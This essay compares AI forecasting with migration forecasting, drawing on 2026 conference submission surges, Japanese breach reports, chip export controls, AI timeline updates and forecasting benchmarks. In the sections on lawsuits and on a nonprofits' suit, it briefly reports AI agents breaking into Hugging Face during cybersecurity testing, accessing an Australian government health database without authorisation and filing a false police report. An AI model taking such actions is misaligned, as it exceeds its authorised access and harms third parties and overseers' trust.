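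Genre and Parpais report that the French firms expect AI to have "a moderately negative impact on employment" over the next three years. In 2029 someone could compare this expectation with what those firms did, but would first have to decide what counts as moderate.

### Surges in papers and in reported breaches

The best test of a forecast comes from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Before the November 2026 deadline for the next conference, STOC's committee wrote that it was "reasonable to expect" 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules to limit submissions. The committee had looked at other conferences. Submissions had risen by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, both theory conferences, and had tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine-learning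 conference.

The committee then adopted its rules. Authors may submit at most five papers, with their names on them, and must make the papers public. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of them explains the work.

In November STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers.

| Forecast | Number | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last year | 800 | 52% too low |
| Growth as at SODA | 1,200 | 28% too low |
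| Growth as at ITCS | 1,328 | 20% too low |
| Middle of the committee's range | 1,400 | 16% too low |
| Top of the committee's range | 1,600 | 4% too low |
| Growth as at ICLR | 2,400 | 44% too high |

The committee's forecast was good, even though the number of papers fell just outside its range. The committee predicted a surge after two flat years by looking at places where the surge had already begun. A model fitted to STOC's own history could not have predicted it. The final total may still fall inside the range, because the list of 1,665 papers dates from before 16 November, and STOC treats any paper without a video by that date as withdrawn. If at least 65 papers drop out, the total will be 1,600 or lower.

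The effect of the rules is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how many papers would have been submitted without them. They may have deterred many authors, in which case the committee would have underestimated the surge by much more than 4%, or they may have had little effect. Border officials who tighten controls after a warning face the same problem.

The committee attributes the growth to AI tools, which make it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The timing is consistent with this explanation, as is the growth at several conferences in the same year. ICLR is weaker evidence than the others because it covers AI, a field that was already growing fast. Its submissions had risen from 12,000 to 20,000 the year before.

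STOC's own records could provide a better test. Its call for papers requires authors to disclose any substantial use of AI, so the committee can count how many reported it. The committee could also compare the number of papers per author with earlier years. That number should rise if AI lets existing researchers write faster, while an influx of newcomers would increase the number of authors.

Reports of data breaches in Japan have surged even more. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day. That is at least seven times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Nobody appears to have published a forecast of this number, and a no-change baseline would have missed nearly all of the increase.

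*Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. This is plausible, because AI agents let attackers try many more targets. But the regulator counts reports, not attacks, and one attack on a company that stores data for a hundred others could produce a hundred reports. The number also depends on how quickly firms discover and report a breach. Reports have clearly increased, but how much of the increase AI caused is still mostly a guess. To estimate it, investigators would need to establish how the attackers got in and judge whether they could have done so without AI.

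### Protest, lawsuits and new commitments

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about how AI might develop, includes a protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026. Its public opinion figures, such as a fifth of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem, are for 2027. Like the migration scenarios, it gives no probabilities for these specific details. A forecast that anyone could score would be "a 15% chance that at least 10,000 people attend one protest against AI in Washington by 31 December 2026".

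Some of the opposition in 2026 came from people whose own work AI was changing. In October, after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) replies that the group speaks only for its members and that many people on social media mocked the sentence. He still wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to behave better, including on the pace of progress. Such statements show that some people are angry, but forecasters need surveys to estimate how many.

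Governments and campaigners went to court. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued five companies to stop them developing more advanced models.

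A forecast of the California suit would have had to combine the chance that an AI agent would break into another company's systems during the year with the chance that a state would sue if that happened. A forecast of Ukrainian refugees before the invasion had to combine two estimates in the same way. Once the break-in happened in July, only the second estimate was needed, and a forecaster could have published a useful one four months before the suit. State attorneys general have a long record of suing companies over data breaches and other harms, which provided a base rate, but there is no such record for lawsuits that ask a court to halt a whole line of research.

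New commitments came faster than the California suit. On 29 September AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, and Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The July break-in came before these commitments, but that order alone does not show that it led to them. Because the companies agreed to a deadline, forecasters can easily ask how many of the six will have hired an auditor by 31 December.

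Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, ask and score dated questions of this kind. The institute has asked its panel of AI experts, for instance, what share of American working hours generative AI will assist in 2030. That is a good question about how much people will use AI at work, but nobody can score the answers yet. A forecaster's strong record on elections or on AI's test results is little evidence of skill at predicting how people will respond to AI, including through protests and lawsuits.

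### Slow institutions and sudden jumps

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects on society will arrive over decades. They distinguish three steps, which are progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and changes in how people and organisations work. The last step is slow because firms have to retrain staff and redesign jobs, and regulators and courts hold back risky uses. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

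Much of the evidence from 2026 fits their view. Most French firms have AI, but most of those have not yet seen productivity gains. The American employment gap has widened at a steady rate of less than half a percentage point a month. Economists at DG Trésor, the French Treasury, think it is still impossible to determine AI's overall effect on jobs, partly because firms' adoption remains modest.

The opposing view is that people will react in jumps. Submissions to STOC doubled after two flat years, and Japan's breach reports rose at least sevenfold in about half a year. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) describes an equally fast change of opinion among mathematicians, who went from believing that AI could not do research to believing that it could solve many research problems within about six months. This is a doctoral student's impression of the field, not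 a survey result, but the conferences' numbers are consistent with it.

These observations are compatible because the reactions need different amounts of cooperation. A researcher can decide alone to write a paper with AI, as can an attacker who uses it against a hundred companies. But a bank that wants to replace its junior analysts with AI has to change its procedures, satisfy its regulator and persuade its managers. Forecasters should expect jumps first where one person can act without permission, and slower change where many people have to agree.

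But institutions sometimes react quickly. STOC rewrote its rules within a single year because submissions were about to surge. An employer can freeze hiring in a week, even if reorganising the work takes years. When organisations watch one another, the slow view and the threshold model can describe different stages of the same process, in which little happens while each organisation waits, and then many act together. Harlev advises journals and hiring committees not to wait for everyone else, which suggests that many of them are waiting.

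Narayanan and Kapoor's historical evidence is also a weaker guide to AI than to earlier technologies. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to use electricity well, but a firm can give its staff a better AI model overnight and use AI to help it reorganise. That could greatly shorten the delay. No break has appeared in the employment data yet, but those data stop before the autumn.

The Stanford team plans to update its figures every month, so they could be used to test both views. If the American gap keeps widening as it did between July 2025 and June 2026, it will be about 23% in June 2027. Someone who expects a jump should publish a higher number and a date. Someone who expects employers to adjust slowly should say how far above 23% the gap would have to be to change their mind.

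## Announced chip controls and published AI forecasts

Since 2022 the United States and the Netherlands have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. Buyers sometimes knew of a restriction months ahead, which gave them the same reason to hurry as migrants facing a border deadline. Company accounts show roughly what they bought. Published forecasts about AI may also change what people do, but there is much less evidence that they do.

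### Chipmaking machines, 2023

The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. In June 2023 the Dutch government said that, from September, makers of chipmaking equipment would need permission to export (AFP, 2023). ASML could still ship two advanced models after that date under a licence for 2023, which the government partly revoked around the end of the year, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). The United States published a further rule on 17 October 2023, which took effect 30 days later, according to ASML's *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023).

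The 2023 shares in the table come from TrendForce, and the 2024 share comes from RTÉ (2024). The euro amounts are calculated from the sales totals in *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 FY2023 Earnings Call* and ASML (2024).

| Quarter | China's share of machine sales | Sales to China | Sales to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 8% | – | – |
| April–June 2023 | 24% | – | – |
| July–September 2023 | 46% | €2.4 billion | €2.9 billion |
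| October–December 2023 | 39% | €2.2 billion | €3.5 billion |
| January–March 2024 | 49% | €1.9 billion | €2.0 billion |

China's share of ASML's machine sales rose by an average of 19 percentage points a quarter up to September 2023. Extending that trend would have wrongly predicted a share of 65% by December and 84% by March. Predicting that sales would collapse after a rush of buying would also have been wrong, because ASML was still selling China almost €2 billion of machines a quarter in early 2024. A forecast that sales would stay at the September quarter's €2.4 billion would have been only 10% too high for the next quarter and 25% too high for the one after.

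China's record 49% share of sales is misleading. Sales to China fell by 12% that quarter, and its share rose only because sales to everyone else fell by 42%.

Accounts differ on whether the jump in 2023 was stockpiling. Bloomberg's *ASML chip-making equipment sales fall as China rushes to secure tools* says that Chinese chipmakers had increased their orders ahead of the controls. On a call with investors, ASML's managers instead said that Chinese customers had placed most of the year's orders in 2022, and that over two years the company had delivered far less than half of what they ordered (ASML, 2023). They said ASML was able to supply the Chinese customers once customers elsewhere postponed their purchases.

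The backlog was large enough to account for the whole increase. If ASML delivered less than half of the orders over two years, the undelivered machines amounted to more than two years of deliveries. China's share of sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 while ASML's revenue grew by 30%, so sales to China rose to about 2.7 times their 2022 level. The increase was equal to about 1.7 years of sales to China at the 2022 level.

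But this explains only why ASML delivered the machines in 2023. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said many of the orders dated from the end of 2022, just after the United States introduced its first broad controls on chips and chipmaking tools in October. Chinese firms may already have guessed that the Dutch would follow. Some of the orders were even older, which suggests ordinary growth. Fear of controls may therefore have inflated orders a year before the deliveries, but a last-minute rush probably explains little of the jump. Orders broken down by date and model would be a better test, since stockpilers should concentrate on the models about to need a licence.

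In January 2024 ASML forecast that the controls would affect 10–15% of its sales in China that year, according to Global Times' *US export curbs to affect 10-15% of 2024 sales in Chinese market* (2024). The 12% fall in the first quarter isn't evidence for the forecast, even though it is within that range, because ASML was estimating sales lost compared with a year without controls, which nobody can observe.

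### AI chips, 2025–2026

The next case came without notice. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip designed for China. Nvidia's managers told investors that the rule had no grace period (NVIDIA, *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule took effect. It could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025).

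The $4.6 billion came from about ten weeks of sales. At that rate, Nvidia would have sold nearly $6 billion in the following quarter, but it told investors to expect a loss of $8 billion in H20 revenue (Fortune, 2025). That is also more than the $7.1 billion it would have sold in the first quarter without the rule, so sales had been on course to grow. It's unclear from the accounts whether Chinese firms wanted more computing power or feared a ban, since buyers can hurry even without notice if they guess that a rule is coming.

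Washington later let Nvidia sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. But in November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). A forecaster who treated American permission as the only obstacle would have wrongly expected large deliveries. Three Chinese companies had ordered more than 3 million weaker graphics cards that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices. On the mainland, the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year. Buyers clearly wanted more chips than they could get, but the price rise could reflect growing demand, fear of future bans, or both.

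On 12 November 2026, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia computing power in data centres abroad because a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had made them fear tighter rules. A week later, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a new rule. Anyone who looked for a rush only after the rule was issued would have counted these earlier attempts as normal demand. The article relies on three unnamed people and describes discussions and enquiries, so it is useful as an early warning but does not show how large the rush was.

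Some business then stopped abruptly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. A forecast based on the reservations of early November would have got the direction of change wrong.

Trade data would not have settled much. China's customs office records where a server was made, while Taiwan's records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Ordinary servers account for part of that gap, and neither count includes rented computing power. A fall in direct sales can greatly overstate a restriction's effect,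 just as a fall in crossings on one route can when migrants switch to another.

### A forecast with a political condition

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes some of the best-known forecasts of AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

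In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to 75%. Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for AI that can replace software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their dates had hardly moved (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

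Then METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. Their methods now give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

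The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which makes it conditional. To predict what will happen, a forecaster also has to estimate the chance of a slowdown, just as someone forecasting displacement has to estimate the chance of a war. Suppose the chance of arrival in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one. If a slowdown has a 5% chance, the overall chance of arrival is 57.5%. If it has a 50% chance, the overall chance is 35%. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about 2027 because they expect different things from governments and companies.

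Forecasters differ in what they expect. *AI 2027* has two endings, and in *Thoughts on AI 2027* a writer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the "Race" ending the only realistic one. For someone with that view, the chance of a slowdown is close to zero, so making a forecast conditional on no slowdown hardly changes it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He notes that joint action by laboratories or governments would push the date back.

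The condition will also make the forecast hard to score. If companies hold back several models for three months and no such AI arrives by the end of 2027, the forecasters could say that the condition wasn't met, while their critics could say that the forecast was simply wrong. Lifland and colleagues also want the condition to fail. In the same post, they call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the most advanced development, so this is a performative forecast, which they hope will prevent what it predicts.

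### Who reacted, and to what

The clearest reaction to a published estimate came from other forecasters. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest reason they changed their forecast. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster pace, and that people should have updated their views months earlier. Publication by a trusted outsider therefore seems to have mattered, although METR's estimate was also better evidence than the companies' statements about themselves.

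Officials and firms have at least paid attention to AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that OpenAI hired him a year after he published a forecast of AI's progress up to 2026. Neither the testimony nor the hiring shows that anyone changed a policy or a product because of a forecast.

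The lawsuit that nonprofits brought against five AI companies on 12 November seems to be a reaction to incidents as well as warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with what AI systems had already done, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also quote warnings from Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2015, Elon Musk in 2014 and 2023, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in 2025 put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

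The timing also suggests that the incidents prompted the suit. Some of the warnings were more than ten years old, while the break-in had happened four months before the suit. The warnings served instead as evidence that the companies knew of the danger. Executives who expect plaintiffs to quote their warnings may give fewer of them in future. But a company that wants to sell shares can't stop giving them altogether. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

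Young mathematicians were also reacting to AI. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs, conducted between 17 September and 8 October. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. In those months, AI companies had announced ten advances in mathematics and computer science, as well as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Several respondents wrote that nobody could predict the job market. Respondents were forming their own expectations from these results, and nothing in the survey ties their answers to a published forecast.

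The 69.9% is a poor guide to how many will leave. A student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 88% counts the same as one whose chance fell from 90% to 20%. The survey spread through department email lists, group chats and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal "temperature check". Like surveys of people's wish to migrate, it measured intentions, such as one respondent's plan to "ignore this and proceed with math for now". Nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI released more than 700 further results on 6 October, and those results may have changed many minds.

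### Do short timelines cause a race or caution?

Some people fear that forecasts warning of an AI race, like the November one, speed it up. If AI that can replace researchers is a year away, a short lead could decide who controls it, and a government that pauses development may give that lead to a rival. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that President Trump favours rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China.

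The opposing argument is that people won't accept the drawbacks of slowing down until they think the danger is close. Lifland and colleagues make this argument. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, has called for a pause. Some heads of AI companies have also said they support slower development.

An early date makes the decision to race or pause urgent, but the choice depends largely on whether people expect to control the AI they build, and also on what rivals will do. A government has a strong reason to build a superhuman AI researcher first if it expects the system to obey it, but would gain little if it agrees with Lifland and colleagues that companies are not on track to align such a system. Three laboratories may all keep going even if each would pause once the other two did, as in Granovetter's threshold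 model.

There is almost no causal evidence for either side. The November forecast appeared alongside METR's findings, days after the midterm elections and during the dispute over chips, so a change in policy that month could have had many causes. The best-documented positions also predate the forecast. Trump already favoured speed, and on 5 August the AI Futures Project published proposals for slowing American development, at a time when its own expected dates were later.

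## What the migration record implies for AI forecasters

Migration forecasters have a much longer record than people who forecast reactions to AI, and a few errors recur in it. The table lists the main forecasts by date, with the largest error in each.

| Case | Forecast | Outcome | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, EU enlargement | June 2003: net migration of 5,000–13,000 a year | 47,000 a year, 2004–2012 | Size, destination |
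| Sweden | July 2015: 74,000 applications in 2015 | 163,000 | Size, destination |
| Germany | August 2015: up to 800,000 asylum seekers in 2015 | About 890,000 | Size, slightly |
| Sweden | October 2015: 100,000–170,000 asylum seekers in 2016 | About 29,000 | Duration |
| Ukraine | March 2022: over 4 million refugees in six months | At least 4.8 million by 7 June | Size |
| US border, four nationalities | December 2022: 273,000 encounters in January–March 2023 | 20,204 | Size |
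| Sudan | March 2023: 4.78 million displaced at the end of 2023 | 9.1 million inside Sudan alone | Onset |
| US border, end of Title 42 | April 2023: 11,000 encounters a day | 4,800 a day in June, 9,700 in December | Onset |
| Syria after Assad | January 2025: scenarios from a slight fall to a new wave | Applications in Europe down 72% | Size |
| Venezuela | Late 2025: 3,000 to over 4 million displaced, depending on US action | No mass influx into Colombia | Cannot be scored: no condition met |
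| EU sea routes | November 2025: central Mediterranean busiest in 2026 | Eastern busiest to October | Destination |
| Spain | January 2026: about 500,000 people to gain legal status | 1,174,978 applications | Size |
| Iran | February 2026: very large refugee movements possible | No mass movement to Europe by August | Cannot be scored: no probability |

The figures for Ukraine and for the end of Title 42 were planning figures.

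Most of these forecasters already knew what would cause the movement but misjudged how many people would respond or where they would go. The British team knew when enlargement would happen, and UNHCR published its figure after the invasion of Ukraine had begun. This pattern is partly an artefact of what gets published, because agencies seldom publish a number for a war they don't expect, so there is no forecast to score. These are also memorable cases rather than a random sample, so their average error would not be a reliable guide to how large such errors usually are.

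In July 2015, Sweden's migration agency, Migrationsverket, mainly misjudged where asylum seekers would go. It expected more of them in Europe but thought that long processing times and poor integration had made Sweden less attractive. In October and November, Sweden instead received over 20% of Europe's asylum seekers, three times its share in the first half of the year. If its share had not changed, about 3,300 people a week would have applied in November instead of 10,000. The real increase in Sweden's share was smaller, because the European total left out many arrivals that Germany had not yet registered.

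In the policy cases, forecasts were too low when governments opened a legal route, as in Britain and Spain, and too high when governments restricted one, as in Sweden in 2016 and for the four nationalities at the US border. Each time, the forecaster had wrongly assumed that rules or behaviour would stay the same.

The conflict cases have no such pattern. The forecasts for Ukraine and Sudan were too low, while the scenarios for Syria after Assad missed a lasting fall in applications, which in the first half of 2026 were 85% below their level two years earlier, according to Ara's *Asylum applications in the EU, at the lowest level* (2026). Nobody announces the course of a war in advance, but a new policy usually has a date and a text, so a forecaster can work out whom it affects.

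A policy change may affect fewer people than the headlines suggest. Migration Policy Institute's *U.S. Border Asylum Policy Enters New Territory Post-Title 42* (2023) reports that American officials were already processing 65% of unauthorised arrivals under ordinary immigration law in the month before Title 42 ended, so the end of the order changed the procedure for only about a third of them.

### What forecasters should do differently

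A forecaster should publish the chance of the trigger separately from the size of the response if it occurs. The Danish Refugee Council's forecast for Sudan did not state the chance of war, so its failure doesn't show whether the council would also have misjudged how many people a war would displace.

When a forecast depends on a decision a government has yet to make, each option needs its own number. Dustmann told the Lords Select Committee on Economic Affairs he was "absolutely sure" that fewer people would have come to Britain if Germany had opened its labour market. The 2003 study could have forecast up to 13,000 a year if Germany opened its labour market and, using the rough method Dustmann later described to Full Fact, 46,000 if it did not. Ministers would then have known which number to use when Germany confirmed its restrictions that November.

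Forecasting models should be scored separately on surge periods, because a model can be accurate overall and still miss every surge, as UNHCR's early yearly model did. Each model should also be compared with a baseline that predicts no change, since such a baseline did about as well as the Foresight model in six African countries. Warnings should include probabilities, which the EU asylum agency's warning about Iran lacked.

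Forecasters should also keep dated public records that define what they are counting. A clear definition would have prevented the confusion over Spain's 500,000. The records should name the source of the outcome figure, since that figure can change. The true number of arrivals in Germany in 2015 became clear only in September 2016, after late registrations were complete, according to the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees' *The 2015 Migration Report* (2016).

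### A worked example: entry-level hiring

Will a major model release cause a sharp fall in entry-level hiring within a year? To make this checkable, a forecaster needs a country, a measure and a threshold. France is a good choice because its administrative records count permanent hires directly. The question could be:

*In any quarter from April 2027 to March 2028, will permanent hires of people aged 21–29 in the most AI-exposed French occupations be at least 25% lower than a year earlier, with a fall at least 15 percentage points larger than in the least exposed occupations?*

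These hires fell by 28% in the 40 months to March 2026, or about 9% a year, so they would not meet the threshold if that trend continued. The comparison with less exposed jobs is meant to exclude most general recessions.

The trigger also needs a definition. Suppose it is the release, between January and March 2027, of a model that completes at least 80% of the tasks on a named test of junior office work. The forecaster gives this a 60% chance, and puts the chance of a sharp fall in hiring at 15% if it happens. Hiring could also fall sharply without a release, for instance because firms make better use of the models they already have. The forecaster gives that a 4% chance. All these probabilities are illustrative. The total is

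P(fall) = (0.60 × 0.15) + (0.40 × 0.04) = 0.106

or about 11%. Using the same four quarters with or without a release gives both branches a definite end.

In this example, the forecast depends more on how employers respond to a release than on whether it happens. Doubling the chance of a sharp fall after a release, from 15% to 30%, would raise the overall chance of a sharp fall to about 20%. Raising the chance of a release from 60% to 90% would bring it only to 14%. Most published AI forecasts are about capabilities, but this forecaster would learn more by studying employers. Two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees already use generative AI, so a release would improve a tool that many of them have. Like the end of Title 42, it could change less than its publicity suggests.

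Now suppose the government announces in April that from July it will pay employers for each young person they hire into an exposed occupation. Employers then have a reason to wait. If they usually hire 1,000 people a month and postpone 300 of those hires each month until July, hiring falls by 30% in the April–June quarter and rises by 30% in the next. The six-month total is unchanged, but the answer to the question is "yes".

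The table assumes that the subsidy, once in force, roughly halves the chance of a sharp fall. It also assumes a 20% chance, independent of everything else, that enough employers wait to cross the threshold.

| Policy | Chance of a sharp fall after a release | Chance without a release | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 15% | 4% | 11% |
| Subsidy that starts without notice | 8% | 2% | 6% |
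| Subsidy announced three months ahead | 26% | 22% | 24% |

The announced subsidy more than doubles the chance of a "yes" even though it makes a lasting fall less likely. The forecaster could avoid most of this increase by requiring the fall to hold over two quarters combined. If the subsidy covered all occupations, the comparison with less exposed jobs would also remove much of the effect.

The forecaster should publish all three totals. An employment agency could compare the relevant total with its own cost-loss ratio, and researchers could score it in 2028. A single answer would be weak evidence of skill, so the forecaster would need many such questions, which are hard to find for AI.

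### Where the comparison fails

UNHCR's model covers 219 countries, or 2,628 country-months a year, and a war in one country leaves most of the others unaffected. AI deployment is closer to one global process, because a company can release a new model in most countries on the same day. A forecaster could follow 200 occupations instead, but they would all be reacting to the same releases. For estimating an average response, n cases with a correlation of ρ between each pair are worth only

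n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With 200 occupations and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five.

Migrants also have to travel, which slows them down and lets officials estimate how many are coming. The head of the US Border Patrol estimated that 60,000 migrants were waiting near the border as Title 42 ended, according to the Migration Policy Institute. A firm can buy access to a new AI model in minutes. Job advertisements and software contracts may give some notice of a firm's plans, but forecasters can't observe firms about to adopt a model the way officials can observe migrants near a border. A firm can also stop using the model just as quickly, so early adoption is a poor guide to how long use will last.

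Another difference is that AI keeps changing while people react to it. The distance from Damascus to Berlin stays the same while a family decides whether to leave, but a firm may still be reorganising around one model when a better one appears. An analyst in 2028 may be unable to tell which release employers were responding to.

Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low as well. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics questions, by the end of the year. One miss at 5% proves little, since events given that probability should happen one time in twenty. A run of misses in the same direction is more serious, although Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem.

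Anticipation, diversion and thresholds should also matter in forecasting how people respond to AI, because they depend on people having choices and watching one another. Migration's base rates and warning times probably do not apply to AI.

Other parallels fit some questions about AI better than migration does. The spread of an AI tool resembles an epidemic, in which growth feeds on itself until people or governments react. Investment in AI companies is more like a housing boom. In both epidemics and housing booms, a forecaster can go badly wrong by extrapolating growth just before it ends.

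Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested AI models on such cases by showing them past figures without labels and asking for a range of future values. More capable models tended to forecast worse, with a rank correlation between capability and accuracy of −0.54 for COVID-19 infections in 60 countries and −0.67 for house prices in 19 American cities, forecast three years ahead from December 2005.

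Merrill and colleagues chose both sets because the growth trend broke, which favours cautious forecasters. But they found a similar, weaker pattern in 1,339 measles seasons that they had not selected this way. When they told the models the country and starting date for COVID-19, more capable models did better. Those models may have used their knowledge of epidemics or simply recalled what happened.

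### How well AI systems forecast sudden breaks

On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

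Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead had been 20 points.

Part of this record looks less impressive when compared with simply copying the market price. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the benchmark's entrants did worse than that price and that none reliably beat it. The superforecasters did not reliably beat it either, so this doesn't contradict the finding of parity. But someone forecasting hiring in French offices will usually have no market price to copy.

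ForecastBench's overall score would not show whether an AI is weak at forecasting surges. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the results, the benchmark also has separate scores for market questions and for questions generated from databases. Neither of these scores is limited to questions about sudden breaks.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, scores rare events separately. It tested 24 models on questions about simulated worlds, each of which was run 1,000 times from the same point to estimate the true probability of an event. In a city-building game, 940 questions covered events with a true probability of 5% or less. The true probability of these events averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. An official who prepares when a forecast reaches 10% would often have acted when the true risk was far too low to justify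 it.

Part of this gap comes from the test, because any uncertain forecaster will appear to overestimate on questions chosen for their low true probability. More capable models overestimated less. Lee and colleagues also used the lowest reasoning settings where they could, so the models may be capable of better forecasts.

The models had trouble with conditional forecasts too. In a strategy game, Lee and colleagues told the models one true fact about the future and asked the same question again. Where the fact made a clear difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. None of the models was more accurate than a base rate that ignored the new fact.

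The models did better on policy interventions. In a simulated epidemic, all 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccination programme. This is encouraging for forecasting each policy option separately, but the models were given the vaccine's exact effectiveness, whereas nobody can tell a forecaster how employers will respond to a subsidy. Alexander reports that experts still think AI is worse than top human forecasters on conditional questions.

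It is not settled whether greater capability makes AI forecasts of fast growth worse. In a test on the same strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models gave worse ranges at the longest horizon, because the upper ends were too high when the growth trend broke. Lee and colleagues later found that more capable models made better numerical forecasts at every horizon. In their games most quantities kept growing and the upper ends of the ranges were too low, so AI forecasters can evidently err in either direction.

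Both studies support scoring the full range of a forecast as well as yes-or-no answers. The models' 90% ranges in the later games contained only 22% to 77% of outcomes. In the earlier test, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but gave worse ranges. On a question such as "Will arrivals exceed last year's?", a forecaster who expects a 10% increase gets the same score as one who expects a 1,000% increase if they are equally confident of a rise.

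The test closest to the causes of displacement is in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026). It asked two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whether deaths in 22 countries would rise at least 30% above their recent level during a 30-day period. Given only the country and the dates, Llama predicted such a rise in all 210 test cases from seven countries that get little news coverage. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, though five occurred, including one in Israel in October 2023.

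A simple regression on recent violence beat both models overall. The regression had data that the models lacked, but adding three months of event counts to the prompts made the models' overall scores worse. These results are a poor guide to current systems, which are much stronger and can search the news. The study design is still worth repeating with current systems because it scores escalations specifically and includes a baseline that assumes recent trends in violence will continue.

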